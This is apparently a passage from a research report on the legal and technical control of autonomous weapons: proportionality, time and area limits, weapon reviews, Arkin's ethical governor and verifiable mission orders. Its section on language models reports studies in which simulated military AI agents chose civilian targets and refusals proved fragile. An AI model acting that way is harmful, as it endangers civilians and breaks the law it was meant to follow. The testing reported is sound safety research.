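In a hypothetical attack, a weapon destroys ten radars. Nine of the strikes harm no civilians, but the tenth destroys a spare radar of little value and kills eight people in the house next to it. Taken alone, the tenth strike is probably unlawful, but the eight deaths may seem acceptable if the commander weighs them against the destruction of all ten radars.

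Risks accumulate in the same way. If each of thirty strikes has an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting something protected, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. A commander who assesses each strike separately might miss this, so planners should assess the whole mission as well as each strike.

Lawyers were already arguing about how broadly to assess military advantage before autonomous weapons. In the declarations that WIPO reproduces, Australia states that military advantage means the advantage from an attack "considered as a whole", and Belgium takes a similar view. The ICRC accepts this within limits. Loitering munitions sent against several radars in one operation to breach an air-defence system may share a single military purpose, so the commander can assess each strike's advantage against that purpose. Unrelated strikes need separate assessments,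 even if the same weapon carries them out.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that states often disagree about autonomous weapons because they already interpreted the law differently, and that autonomy magnifies the difference. The finding comes from an earlier study by the three writers' employer, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

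One existing rule supports Roff and Moyes. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids attackers to bombard a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one. Strictly, the rule covers only bombardment, so it does not apply to a munition that hits each objective precisely. But the drafters evidently saw the danger of making a single decision about everything in a large area that contains several targets.

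### How tight the bounds must be

Schmitt, Thurnher and the British military lawyer William Boothby hold that judgements made during planning can satisfy the law if the conditions of use are limited enough. Remote desert and open ocean are the easiest cases, since planners can be fairly confident about what a weapon will encounter there. Cruise missiles are a good precedent for this view, because they may fly for an hour or more after launch and few lawyers think their use unlawful merely because nobody can turn them back.

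A cruise missile, however, is usually aimed at a particular building that somebody has examined. Sari argues that part of the duty to check a target lasts until the system finds the actual object. That argument applies to a weapon that still has to search for its target.

Some lawyers go further than Schmitt and his colleagues and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a sufficiently capable machine could do it after launch. If they are right, directives become much less important, because the machine could make a fresh judgement during the operation. But the article's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" most naturally means people. A machine also cannot answer for its analysis in court, so someone would still need to decide before launch that the analysis would be good enough to rely on.

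The ICRC agrees that bounds can make advance judgement possible, and wants a treaty to impose them. Its paper of December 2025 proposes to:

- prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- prohibit weapons that target people directly
- restrict other autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature
- limit the duration, area and number of engagements
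- allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- require effective supervision and the ability to intervene, as far as feasible.

The first prohibition would probably cover weapons that keep learning after activation, as well as some swarms. If a swarm's behaviour emerges from interactions that planners can describe only through probabilities, the ICRC doubts that a commander could direct it or limit its effects as the law requires.

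The two sides differ mainly over places where civilians live. Schmitt, Thurnher and Boothby would let planners weigh the likely harm there, as they do for other weapons. The ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from these places. One objection to the ICRC's position is that a commander who may lawfully shell a radar near a village could end up using inaccurate artillery because the treaty ruled out a more precise autonomous munition. The ICRC's best reply is that common limits provide clarity, while states that apply the general rules separately will reach different answers. The ICRC also suspects that militaries will gradually loosen the restraints they observe today.

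It is also unclear how sure the commander must be. The ICRC says users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every weapon, because any weapon may malfunction. Elsewhere the ICRC refers to reasonably foreseeable changes and a reasonable degree of certainty, which is a more workable standard, but two reasonable officers could apply it differently. The proposals contain no figures for hours, square kilometres or strikes.

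### Time limits in the law of mines

States were more specific in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which ties a weapon's lifetime to human control. Its one-hour limit on free-floating contact mines, mentioned earlier, runs from when the person who laid the mine stops controlling it, so a mine that a crew still controls need not expire. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

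The convention sets no fixed period for mines that stay anchored, but the states at war undertake to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If they can no longer watch the mines, they must announce the danger zones to shipping as soon as military needs permit.

Amended Protocol II of 1996, the landmine agreement under the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, sets numerical limits on how often mines may fail to disable themselves. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines, these limits would allow up to 1,000 to remain live after 30 days and 10 after 120 days.

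Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand can avoid the 30-day rule if they fence and mark the minefield and have military personnel monitor it. Supervision and expiry are therefore alternatives, as they are in the ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons. The protocol also requires scattered anti-vehicle mines, to the extent feasible, to stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. In similar wording, the ICRC would require an autonomous weapon that nobody can monitor and deactivate to stop functioning as one when it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched.

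The same protocol helps to explain "feasible" by listing relevant circumstances, including the effects on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists and the availability of alternatives. This supports the view that commanders must justify choosing an unattended weapon as well as how they use it.

The 2008 ban on cluster munitions also sets a precedent for limiting numbers. It exempts a weapon that scatters submunitions only if, among other conditions, the weapon contains fewer than ten, and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

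These figures should not be copied directly, because thirty days would be far too long for a munition that flies around looking for targets, and an hour might be too short for a slow submarine in an empty ocean. But the mine treaties show that states can agree on time limits and reliability rates that engineers can test. They also show that expiry does not always make a weapon acceptable, because most states later banned all anti-personnel mines in 1997, including those that self-destruct.

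### Command and command responsibility

Article 43 of the Protocol defines armed forces as organised forces, groups and units under a command that is responsible for the conduct of its subordinates. They must have a disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. The rule covers how people are organised, and a loitering munition is equipment, so the unit that launches it can meet the rule even if the munition takes no orders after launch.

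The requirement is more specific for ships, because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commander, a commissioned officer, and by a crew under military discipline. In *The Legal Requirement for Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (2022), Rain Liivoja, Eve Massingham and Simon McKenzie examine what such rules mean for platforms with nobody on board. Their test, which Devitt adopts, is whether the platform has an "adequate connection" to an identifiable human, and it would presumably allow command from a distance. A directive helps identify that human because it names the officer. Whether the connection is adequate would still depend on how much the directive determines, so an officer who signs a vague order would have only a weak connection to what the platform does.

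Article 86 of the Protocol sets out a different rule, command responsibility. Superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or was going to commit it, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller proposes this doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. The doctrine is attractive because it connects responsibility with knowledge and the power to act.

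The doctrine of command responsibility does not transfer directly to a weapon, because it needs a subordinate who commits a breach, and a munition cannot commit one. The officer who signs the directive is already responsible for his or her own attack, so there is no need to treat the machine as a subordinate. The doctrine fits that officer's superior much better. Suppose a colonel learns that a captain keeps authorising missions over inhabited valleys with no expiry time, and that one of them has already hit a farm. The colonel can refuse the next directive, order tighter limits and start an investigation. A colonel who does nothing is in the same position as any other superior who ignores warning signs.

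Records therefore matter legally as well as practically. If data from the first mission show that the munition nearly struck a tractor, the commander has information that makes a repetition foreseeable and can no longer credibly argue that nobody could have known.

### Reviewing a weapon whose settings change

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers make this judgement long before any particular attack, based on the weapon's normal or expected use. This standard works well enough for a rifle.

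An autonomous weapon can behave like several different weapons, depending on its settings. Suppose one munition accepts 20 target profiles, and reviewers distinguish 10 kinds of terrain and 8 durations. That makes 1,600 combinations, even without counting weather or jamming. Some would be clearly lawful, such as searching for warships in mid-ocean for an hour, while others would be close to blind firing.

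Reviewers can't test every combination, so the practical solution is to approve an envelope, a set of limits within which they have good evidence of how the weapon behaves. The approval might cover four radar types, in open country, for up to two hours. A commander's directive could then narrow those limits but not exceed them. The commander can also see from the envelope which questions the reviewers left unanswered, such as who lives in the area.

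The hard cases arise when someone changes the weapon between the review and the mission. The ICRC considers a new review necessary if a modification alters the weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. By that standard, loading a new target profile the night before a mission would seem to need its own review, since the profile determines what the weapon attacks. Armies will be reluctant to wait for one. They could instead review the process for making profiles and require each new profile to pass a fixed set of tests, but a lawyer would still have to check what the tests leave out.

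A review cannot replace the judgement about a particular attack. Reviewers may establish that a munition reliably recognises radars without knowing that the enemy will later park its radars next to clinics.

### A worked case

UNIDIR's compendium is meant to help lawyers, officers and engineers practise this kind of analysis. It covers land, sea and air, in international and civil wars. Persi Paoli and colleagues give no legal conclusions, and leave users to apply their own state's doctrine and vary the operational conditions. They intend it partly for testing rules of engagement and training legal advisers. The announcement for UNIDIR's *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026), apparently the same work under an earlier title, describes scenarios with questions about legal compliance.

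Users could work through the following invented case in the same way. In a war between two states, a commander wants to open a corridor for aircraft. Staff have seen several mobile radars of one type in an upland area of 12 by 10 kilometres, which also contains two herders' camps and a village with a clinic. The commander plans to send six munitions at two in the morning. Each can strike once, searches for up to 90 minutes and reacts only to signals from that type of radar. Jamming will cut the link to the munitions soon after launch.

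Verification looks manageable because the radars are military by nature and the staff can check whether any civilian transmitter in the area produces a similar signal. They should keep checking until launch, because the commander can still call off the mission until then.

The staff then estimate that each strike has a 1 in 100 chance of killing four people near a camp, and a 1 in 500 chance of killing 30 people because a radar has moved next to the clinic. Over six strikes, the expected deaths are 6 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.24 near the camps and 6 × 0.002 × 30 = 0.36 at the clinic, or 0.6 in total. A commander might well consider this proportionate for six radars.

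But more than half of that average comes from one unlikely event in which 30 people die for a single radar. Does the law allow the commander to spread those deaths across the whole operation? An attacker could argue that a 1 in 500 event is not something the attack "may be expected" to cause. On the ICRC's view, planners must examine each strike they can reasonably foresee, and the strike beside the clinic would almost certainly be excessive. The shared purpose of opening a corridor may make each radar a more valuable target, but it is hard to imagine it justifying the deaths of 30 patients and nurses.

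The planners can avoid settling the argument by excluding the village from the search area, with a margin wide enough for the munition's errors in locating a signal. This removes the 0.36 and leaves the 0.24. The drawback is that any radar in the village is then safe from these munitions. A radar crew that moved there to use the villagers as a shield would be breaking the law, but Article 51 states that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians.

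The choice of weapon needs more thought. A crewed relay aircraft could restore the link, but it would have to fly within range of the radars. Australia's declaration counts the security of the attacking forces as part of military advantage, so a legal adviser could reasonably accept 90 minutes without contact. That argument would be much weaker if an uncrewed relay were available. A specific warning would allow the radar crews to switch off and leave, but a general broadcast telling civilians to keep away from military vehicles would have almost no drawback. Any munition that has found no target by half past three must make itself harmless, away from the camps.

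If the munitions search for nine hours instead, the staff's information about the radars' positions will be out of date well before the end, because the crews move about every six hours. At dawn the herders leave their camps and traffic appears on the road, so the night-time estimate of harm no longer applies. The aircraft will have passed through the corridor hours earlier, so destroying a radar at ten in the morning will bring less advantage than the commander assumed. The weapon, target profile and area are unchanged, but an adviser who approved the first mission should refuse the second unless someone can restore the link or shorten the search.

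## Turning rules of engagement and agreements into software

The legal adviser in that example could approve the six munitions because the mission was limited to 90 minutes, one type of radar, and an area that excluded the village. A munition can keep to such limits only if somebody has rewritten them in terms that software can check. "Stay out of the village" becomes a set of map coordinates with a margin around them, which the munition repeatedly compares with its estimated position.

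Some orders are easy to rewrite in this way, and others are nearly impossible:

| Order | What the software checks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only before noon | A clock | Very little |
| Fire no more than two torpedoes | A counter | Very little |
| Attack only inside this area | Estimated position against map coordinates | Jamming or drift makes the position wrong |
| Do not fire within 1 km of a hospital | The target's position against a map of hospitals | The map leaves out a hospital |
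| Attack only this class of frigate | A recogniser's score against a threshold | The recogniser mistakes another ship for a frigate |
| Fire on ships that show hostile intent | A stand-in, such as a ship that ignores warnings and approaches at over 30 knots | Harmless people fit the stand-in, or attackers avoid it |
| Do not cause excessive harm to civilians | A stand-in, such as a ceiling on estimated deaths | The estimate is wrong, or the ceiling is wrong for this target |

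Position is harder to check than time, especially for an underwater vehicle, which can't receive satellite signals and has to estimate how far it has drifted. If the error in its estimated position grows by half a kilometre a day, a 72-hour patrol needs a margin of at least 1.5 kilometres around anything it must avoid. Engineers can also measure a recogniser's errors, but how often its identifications are right depends on which other ships are around, as the frigate example showed.

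No sensor can measure hostile intent, because it concerns what people plan to do. An officer judges it from behaviour and context, but planners have to replace it with something measurable, and the software then applies only that substitute. A boat that races towards an armed vessel and doesn't answer radio calls may be full of explosives, or it may carry refugees who have no radio.

Whoever chose 30 knots has therefore written part of the rules of engagement. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), the American roboticists Arkin, Wagner and Duncan say that the people who translate such rules for a machine bear great responsibility, as do those who write them. If the translator is an engineer at a contractor, a commander could sign a directive without knowing what it means in practice. A good directive would show each stand-in, such as 30 knots, beside the order it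 replaces.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the best-known attempt to build the law of war and rules of engagement into a robot. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) gives the motive, which is that the robot itself must keep to moral standards as autonomy moves people further from the final decision.

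The original 2007 design, whose abstract appears in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, had four parts. The first suppressed unethical actions, the second built ethical limits into the robot's ordinary behaviour, the third used something modelled on emotion to adjust the robot after an unethical action, and the fourth informed operators of their responsibilities. Arkin's group named the first part the "ethical governor", after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

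The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks whether the identification is certain enough. People set the threshold before the mission.
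3. It retrieves the active constraints. Those from the law of war stay in long-term memory, while short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for this mission. Each constraint contains a logical formula and a description that people can read.
4. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
5. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires an attack, the governor suppresses it.
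6. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm for the importance of the target, the governor suppresses the attack.

The fourth and fifth steps allow an attack only when no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. For prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and obligations O₁ to Oₘ, this condition is ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ).

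Arkin's group required an obligation because they thought permission alone was not enough to justify killing. The robot therefore can't attack something merely because nobody thought to forbid it, so it holds fire by default, much as it would with a list of conditions for firing. One obligation in their demonstration, though, was to engage enemy convoys. Human soldiers usually have permission to attack and can still choose not to, but the robot has no such discretion once all the governor's tests are met.

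The formula also treats missing information differently for obligations and prohibitions. The robot holds fire if it has no evidence that an obligation applies, but a prohibition stops it only if it has evidence that the prohibition applies. If a clinic is missing from the map, the robot has no evidence of it, so the rule against hitting medical facilities presumably never takes effect. Planners could fix this by making the check a condition for attacking, for example by requiring that a person has confirmed within the last two hours that there is no clinic within 500 metres. The weapon would then hold fire once the confirmation expired, but it would also miss more opportunities to attack targets.

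### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor with a simulated uncrewed aircraft carrying missiles and guided bombs. They programmed the aircraft's controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

In one simulation, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted kill zone. The governor applied a prohibition on attacking near cultural landmarks and suppressed the attack. The scenario is based on a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

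In another scenario, the aircraft found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor rejected every release position from which the bomb would damage either building. It then chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

What happened to the taxi depended on a grid. Planners rate a target's importance from one to five, and the grid shows whether that rating justifies no, low, medium or high harm to civilians. A rating of two justifies low harm at most, and a rating of five justifies even high harm. The designers stressed that these values were hypothetical. A real force would have to choose its own, and these could go out of date, like the ceilings on civilian harm that Schmitt and Thurnher suggested.

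In both simulations, the governor also had correct information about which people were enemy fighters and which building was the hospital. The designers acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of their research, though they expected it to become possible. The demonstrations therefore show that the logic gives the intended answers when its premises are true. If a recogniser had labelled a wedding party, away from any landmark, as a gathering of fighters, the same logic would have allowed the attack.

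### Accepting responsibility before launch

Arkin and his co-workers also built part of the "responsibility advisor", the component that advises operators. It is probably the closest thing to a working version of the signature on Devitt's directive. The operator enters their name, military identity number and the date of their last training, and chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The screen then shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each one. Next, it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

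Arkin and colleagues offer this as an answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap, which they think can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage of deployment. Their system clearly records who accepted what. But people may accept responsibility without reading the terms, as they do with software licences, and a typed name is no better evidence of real control than a signature.

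In the published test, one of the experimenters acted as a naive user and went through two missions, the cemetery and a case based on video of a helicopter crew whose pilot is instructed to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions in both. The test did not address the more important question of whether people who used the advisor would follow the law more closely than people who did not. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to find out.

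The design also lets people override the governor. One operator can stop an attack immediately, but releasing the robot from a prohibition takes two authorised people, and the system reports the release to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to omit the power to release the robot, so that it can err only by not firing. Neither override works once the communications link is lost.

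Their formula for the override shows how turning a rule into software can change its meaning. It uses an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot firing. A second later a bus drives into view, and the governor now forbids the attack. If the override is still on, the formula reverses the prohibition and permits the robot to fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software requires both authorisations whenever the result changes, not only when somebody presses the button. Separate commands to forbid and permit firing would be safer.

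When the technology writer Paul Hyman asked whether the Defense Department intended to use the architecture, Arkin said he did not know. He said he had handed in the project and received little or no feedback.

### Missions with three outcomes

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California objected in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* that existing approaches to robot ethics were either highly abstract or built into one robot in a way nobody could repeat on another. They wanted orders that a naval officer could read and many different vehicles could carry out.

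They write a mission as a set of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or the breach (or imminent breach) of a constraint, and the orders state what the vehicle does next in each case. In one of their examples, an underwater vehicle is to search an area, collect a sample, search a second area, meet another vehicle and return. Throughout the first four goals, it must stay at least 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or 20 metres below the surface. If it can't search the first area without breaking a constraint, it skips the sampling and goes straight to the meeting.

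A person can rehearse the whole mission by playing the part of the vehicle. The computer announces a goal, the person answers that it succeeded, failed or hit a constraint, and the computer announces the next one. The orders contain no loops or dead ends, so the mission always finishes. With five goals and three outcomes each, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 different sequences, and usually far fewer. The researchers also insist that the vehicle run the same orders the operator approved, so that no later translation can change their meaning.

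In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recall how researchers learned the value of this simplicity from two of the school's underwater vehicles. The school's first, Phoenix, used a form of logic meant to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning, and the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such missions correct. Its successor, Aries, used a finite set of steps, so they could prove its missions correct by checking every possible outcome.

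Carrying out a single goal can still require complicated behaviour. Searching an unknown area involves loops, and nobody can test the search on every possible seabed. The researchers therefore give each goal a time limit. A search that exceeds its limit counts as a failure, and the orders already state what happens after a failure.

Brutzman and colleagues encode rules of engagement in the same structure, as conditions for a goal's success, time limits, or constraints such as safe zones and periods when the vehicle has permission to act. They then translate the orders into an "ontology", a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, so software can search for contradictions and missing prerequisites. For example, it could catch an order to attack a ship that another order puts off limits.

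The report covers four naval missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to a trap in which the enemy makes a warship's electronic signals come from a hospital ship. In one version of the trap, a swarm of robots immediately attacks the hospital ship, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other, the robots must first compare the signals with other evidence about the ship's identity, and a human must confirm the result and authorise lethal force. That requirement is not met, so the robots report the threat and search for the real attacker.

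The better version depends on a human being available during the mission. A vessel that is out of contact would have to hold fire, which is safe for the hospital ship but leaves the fleet undefended if the signals are real. The scenario also complicates the view, on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* page, that telling friend from foe is much simpler at sea than on land, though that may be true when signals are honest.

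Phoenix and Aries both went to sea, but neither carried ethical constraints. In an undated project summary, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman describes the method as demonstrated in tests and simulation, with field experiments still to come. Raytheon, a missile manufacturer, paid for the 2020 report and employs one of its three writers. These ties are a reason to want independent trials, though they don't make the logic wrong.

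### The frigate patrol in five goals

The 72-hour patrol described earlier could have orders like these, in which the contingency is a surrender:

| Goal | Success | Failure | Breach of a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and identify a frigate of the authorised class | More than 99 per cent certain: go to 2 | No frigate by hour 60: go to 5 | Sensors damaged: go to 5 |
| 2. Move closer and look for signs of surrender | No sign: go to 3 | Check not finished in 20 minutes: go to 5 | Any sign of surrender: go to 4 |
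| 3. Attack | Frigate disabled: go to 4 | Frigate escapes: go to 5 | Sign of surrender, or civilian boat appears: go to 4 |
| 4. Hold fire, break radio silence and report the position | Somebody answers: go to 5 | No answer in six hours: go to 5 | Vessel comes under fire: go to 5 |
| 5. Lock the weapons and go home | Arrives: end | Cannot reach base: stop and transmit position | Safety equipment fails: stop and transmit position |

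These orders allow 39 sequences of outcomes, which an officer could read in an afternoon. Reading them exposes a problem in the second goal, where "no sign" counts as success and leads to an attack. In thick fog, the vessel would find no sign of surrender because it could not see the frigate's mast. The planners should change the condition to "a clear view of the mast, a working radio receiver and no sign of surrender". The goal would then fail in fog, and the vessel would go home.

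The third goal does not solve the problem of a frigate that surrenders while a torpedo is on its way, unless the designers have provided a way to recall the torpedo.

Planners could add goals for events such as ceasefires and distress calls, but the more they add, the harder the orders become for a person to review. A mission with 20 goals could have up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. Officers could still inspect each of the 60 branches separately, but they could no longer read every combination.

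### Agreements between an operator and a machine

The mission planning agreements introduced earlier can also specify when a machine hands a task back to a person. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, propose "work agreements" for human-robot disaster response teams. These teams must reassign tasks as conditions change, while taking account of trust and of values such as safety, health and privacy. For example, a firefighter's agreement with a robot might allow it to search a building alone but require it to ask before sending video of an injured person.

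In an earlier paper, *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (2015), Giele, Mioch and colleagues designed a model that sets a robot's level of autonomy for each task based on the operator's mental workload and the effort of switching. An overloaded operator would hand over more work to the robot, but not so often that the handovers themselves became a burden.

The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller compares delegation to a sports team's playbook. Coach and players learn a set of plays in advance, so the coach can call one by name and the players fill in the details. An operator could likewise call "patrol this strait" and leave the route to the machine, or specify the route and speed as well. In 2005, Raja Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple playbook with people supervising up to eight simulated robots in capture the flag. The playbook raised the success rate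 and shortened the games when opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People did better still when they could combine plays with direct control of individual robots. In another experiment, more flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

The players could watch the game and step in, so these results support flexible delegation when operators have a working link to the machine. They are weaker evidence for delegation to a machine that nobody can reach, because operators then lose direct control, which was the part that helped most when combined with plays.

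For the frigate patrol, everything that operator and vessel might otherwise renegotiate has to be in the agreement before launch. Its reporting terms might be as follows:

- Before launch, the vessel reports any condition that its sensors cannot check. A rule about white flags is useless if its camera cannot see one at the planned distance.
- During the patrol, it breaks radio silence only for a surrender, people in distress, or damage that leaves its weapons unsafe.
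- When contact returns, it reports every ship it considered attacking, including those it spared, and any constraint that it came close to breaking.

The report before launch is the most useful because people can still act on it. A soldier who receives an impossible order can object, but a machine will report the problem only if engineers have built it to check its orders against its sensors.

The agreement must also define what the weapon does if nobody answers within a time limit, such as ten minutes. Holding fire leaves the decision to attack with people, while attacking means that a broken radio counts as consent. The two rules differ by a single word in the order and perhaps a single character in the software, so reviewers should check which rule applies to every time limit.

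### Testing language models on the law of war

Planners could instead give the written rules to a large language model to interpret. The model can work with a phrase like "hostile intent" directly, without a stand-in based on speed. But nobody can list all its possible responses beforehand. Brutzman and colleagues reject systems based on statistical pattern recognition for the highest level of mission control because they consider them inherently unpredictable. Armed forces may still use language models to help plan missions, where a person can check the result.

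*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests how well such models follow American military doctrine. Its 519 questions, in 12 categories, draw on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. It tested 21 commercial and open-source models for accuracy and refusal, and found large differences between models and systematic failures. Measuring both is useful because a model that refused every question about targets would never recommend an unlawful attack, but would be useless to someone planning a lawful one.

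Models have refused most requests whose unlawful purpose is obvious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent. The paper nevertheless describes these refusals as fragile.

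The results were much worse when models had to choose targets themselves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three world regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting as military agents over several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o had refused almost every open request to break the law, yet it chose civilian targets when managing a conflict, probably because the illegal purpose was explicit in the refusal test's prompts but not in a list of possible targets.

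*WARBENCH* (2026) also tests leading commercial models in military scenarios under extreme stress, to uncover hidden failures and blind spots about international law. Developers have since released stronger models than the three Drinkall tested, so his rates may not apply to current ones. But tests of whether a newer model would follow a directive should cover whole missions as well as forbidden requests.

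These tests also share the main assumption of Arkin's simulations, that the system has an accurate description of the situation. A model that reads about a school in a scenario doesn't have to identify the school from a blurred image. A model could answer every legal question correctly and still recommend an unlawful strike because a sensor supplied the wrong description.

### DARPA's attempt to measure readiness

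DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is looking for a more general measure through its *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme aims to quantify how ethically difficult a particular use of an autonomous system is and how ready the system is for that use. It makes sense to measure these separately because a vessel that is ready to patrol the open ocean may be far from ready for a crowded harbour.

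DARPA asked bidders to break down the relevant ethical values systematically, find ways to evaluate and quantify them, and build a prototype evaluation system. In December 2024, it announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The 24-month programme has two phases. As of October 2026, no results appear to be public.

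Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the intended framework to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers still use to describe how mature a technology is. Engineers can usually agree on whether a part has worked in a laboratory or in the field, but they have no comparable way to agree on how much harder it is to recognise a surrender than to avoid a hospital.

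A single score could also hide a serious failure. If a benchmark gives equal weight to 20 kinds of event, a system would score 95 per cent if it handled 19 perfectly but always attacked people who surrender. A commander would need separate results for each kind of event, and a minimum standard for those that could lead to an unlawful killing.

### What a proof covers

Suppose engineers prove that the patrol vessel's software never fires outside its area, after its deadline or with an identification score below 99 per cent. This would be valuable because a proof can cover every possible input, not only those somebody tested. It would also remove an unusual danger of software, that the same mistake may be in every vessel in the fleet. Such proofs are realistic for a small program that checks clear conditions, or for a mission with 39 possible sequences.

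But the proof covers only how the software responds to a score of 99 per cent, and a ship with that score may still be a ferry. Only tests of the recogniser can show how often this happens. To be 95 per cent confident that it makes fewer than one error per 1,000 ships, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The trials would also need to resemble the mission. Testing on pictures taken in clear weather would give the commander little evidence of how well the recogniser works in fog or against an enemy who disguises ships.

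The rules can be wrong even when the software obeys them and the recogniser works. If the rules treat high speed as a sign of hostile intent, a vessel that correctly measures a refugee boat's speed at 32 knots and follows them will fire on the refugees. An ontology can be used to find contradictions between rules, but not to find that a rule about refugees is missing.

A navy that advertised its weapon as "formally verified" might have removed only a small part of the danger, which matters when people decide where to spend their effort. To take invented numbers, if a mission had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful strike through a software error, 1 in 200 through a mistaken identification, and 1 in 500 through a bad rule, the total risk would be about 0.71 per cent, assuming the risks were independent. A perfect proof of the software would reduce it to about 0.70 per cent. The software risk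 could be far higher in an untested program.

People have to judge whether the rules are right, but planners can make that judgement systematic. They could show experienced officers a hundred recorded encounters at sea, ask which boats showed hostile intent, and compare the answers with the results of the software's rule, which uses speed and distance as a stand-in for intent. If the rule would have led to attacks on ten boats that the officers would have spared, the planners should rewrite it. If the officers disagree with each other, no speed or distance threshold will match all their judgements, and the commander will have to decide before launch which mistakes are worse.

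## Controlled studies of decisions made in advance

A commander who decides before launch which mistakes are worse is choosing for a situation that has not happened yet. Researchers have tested how well people make such choices in two settings. Doctors have studied medical advance directives for decades, with thousands of patients, and a much smaller group of experimenters has asked people to hand moral choices to machines. Neither group tested a weapon under a real directive, so their findings apply to weapons only by analogy. The medical findings deserve more attention because Devitt's advance control directive is based on the medical procedure, which has a long and mostly disappointing record.

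### A large trial that changed nothing

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports on SUPPORT, a study at five American teaching hospitals. For the first two years, the researchers observed 4,301 adults with life-threatening illnesses without intervening. Only 47 per cent of physicians knew when a patient preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. Physicians wrote 46 per cent of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death.

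The researchers spent the next two years trying to fix this. They randomised another 4,804 patients and their doctors by specialty group, with 2,652 patients getting extra help and 2,152 ordinary care. Doctors in the first group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving for up to six months, the likely outcome of CPR and the likely level of disability after two months. A specially trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to find out what the patient wanted and encourage advance planning.

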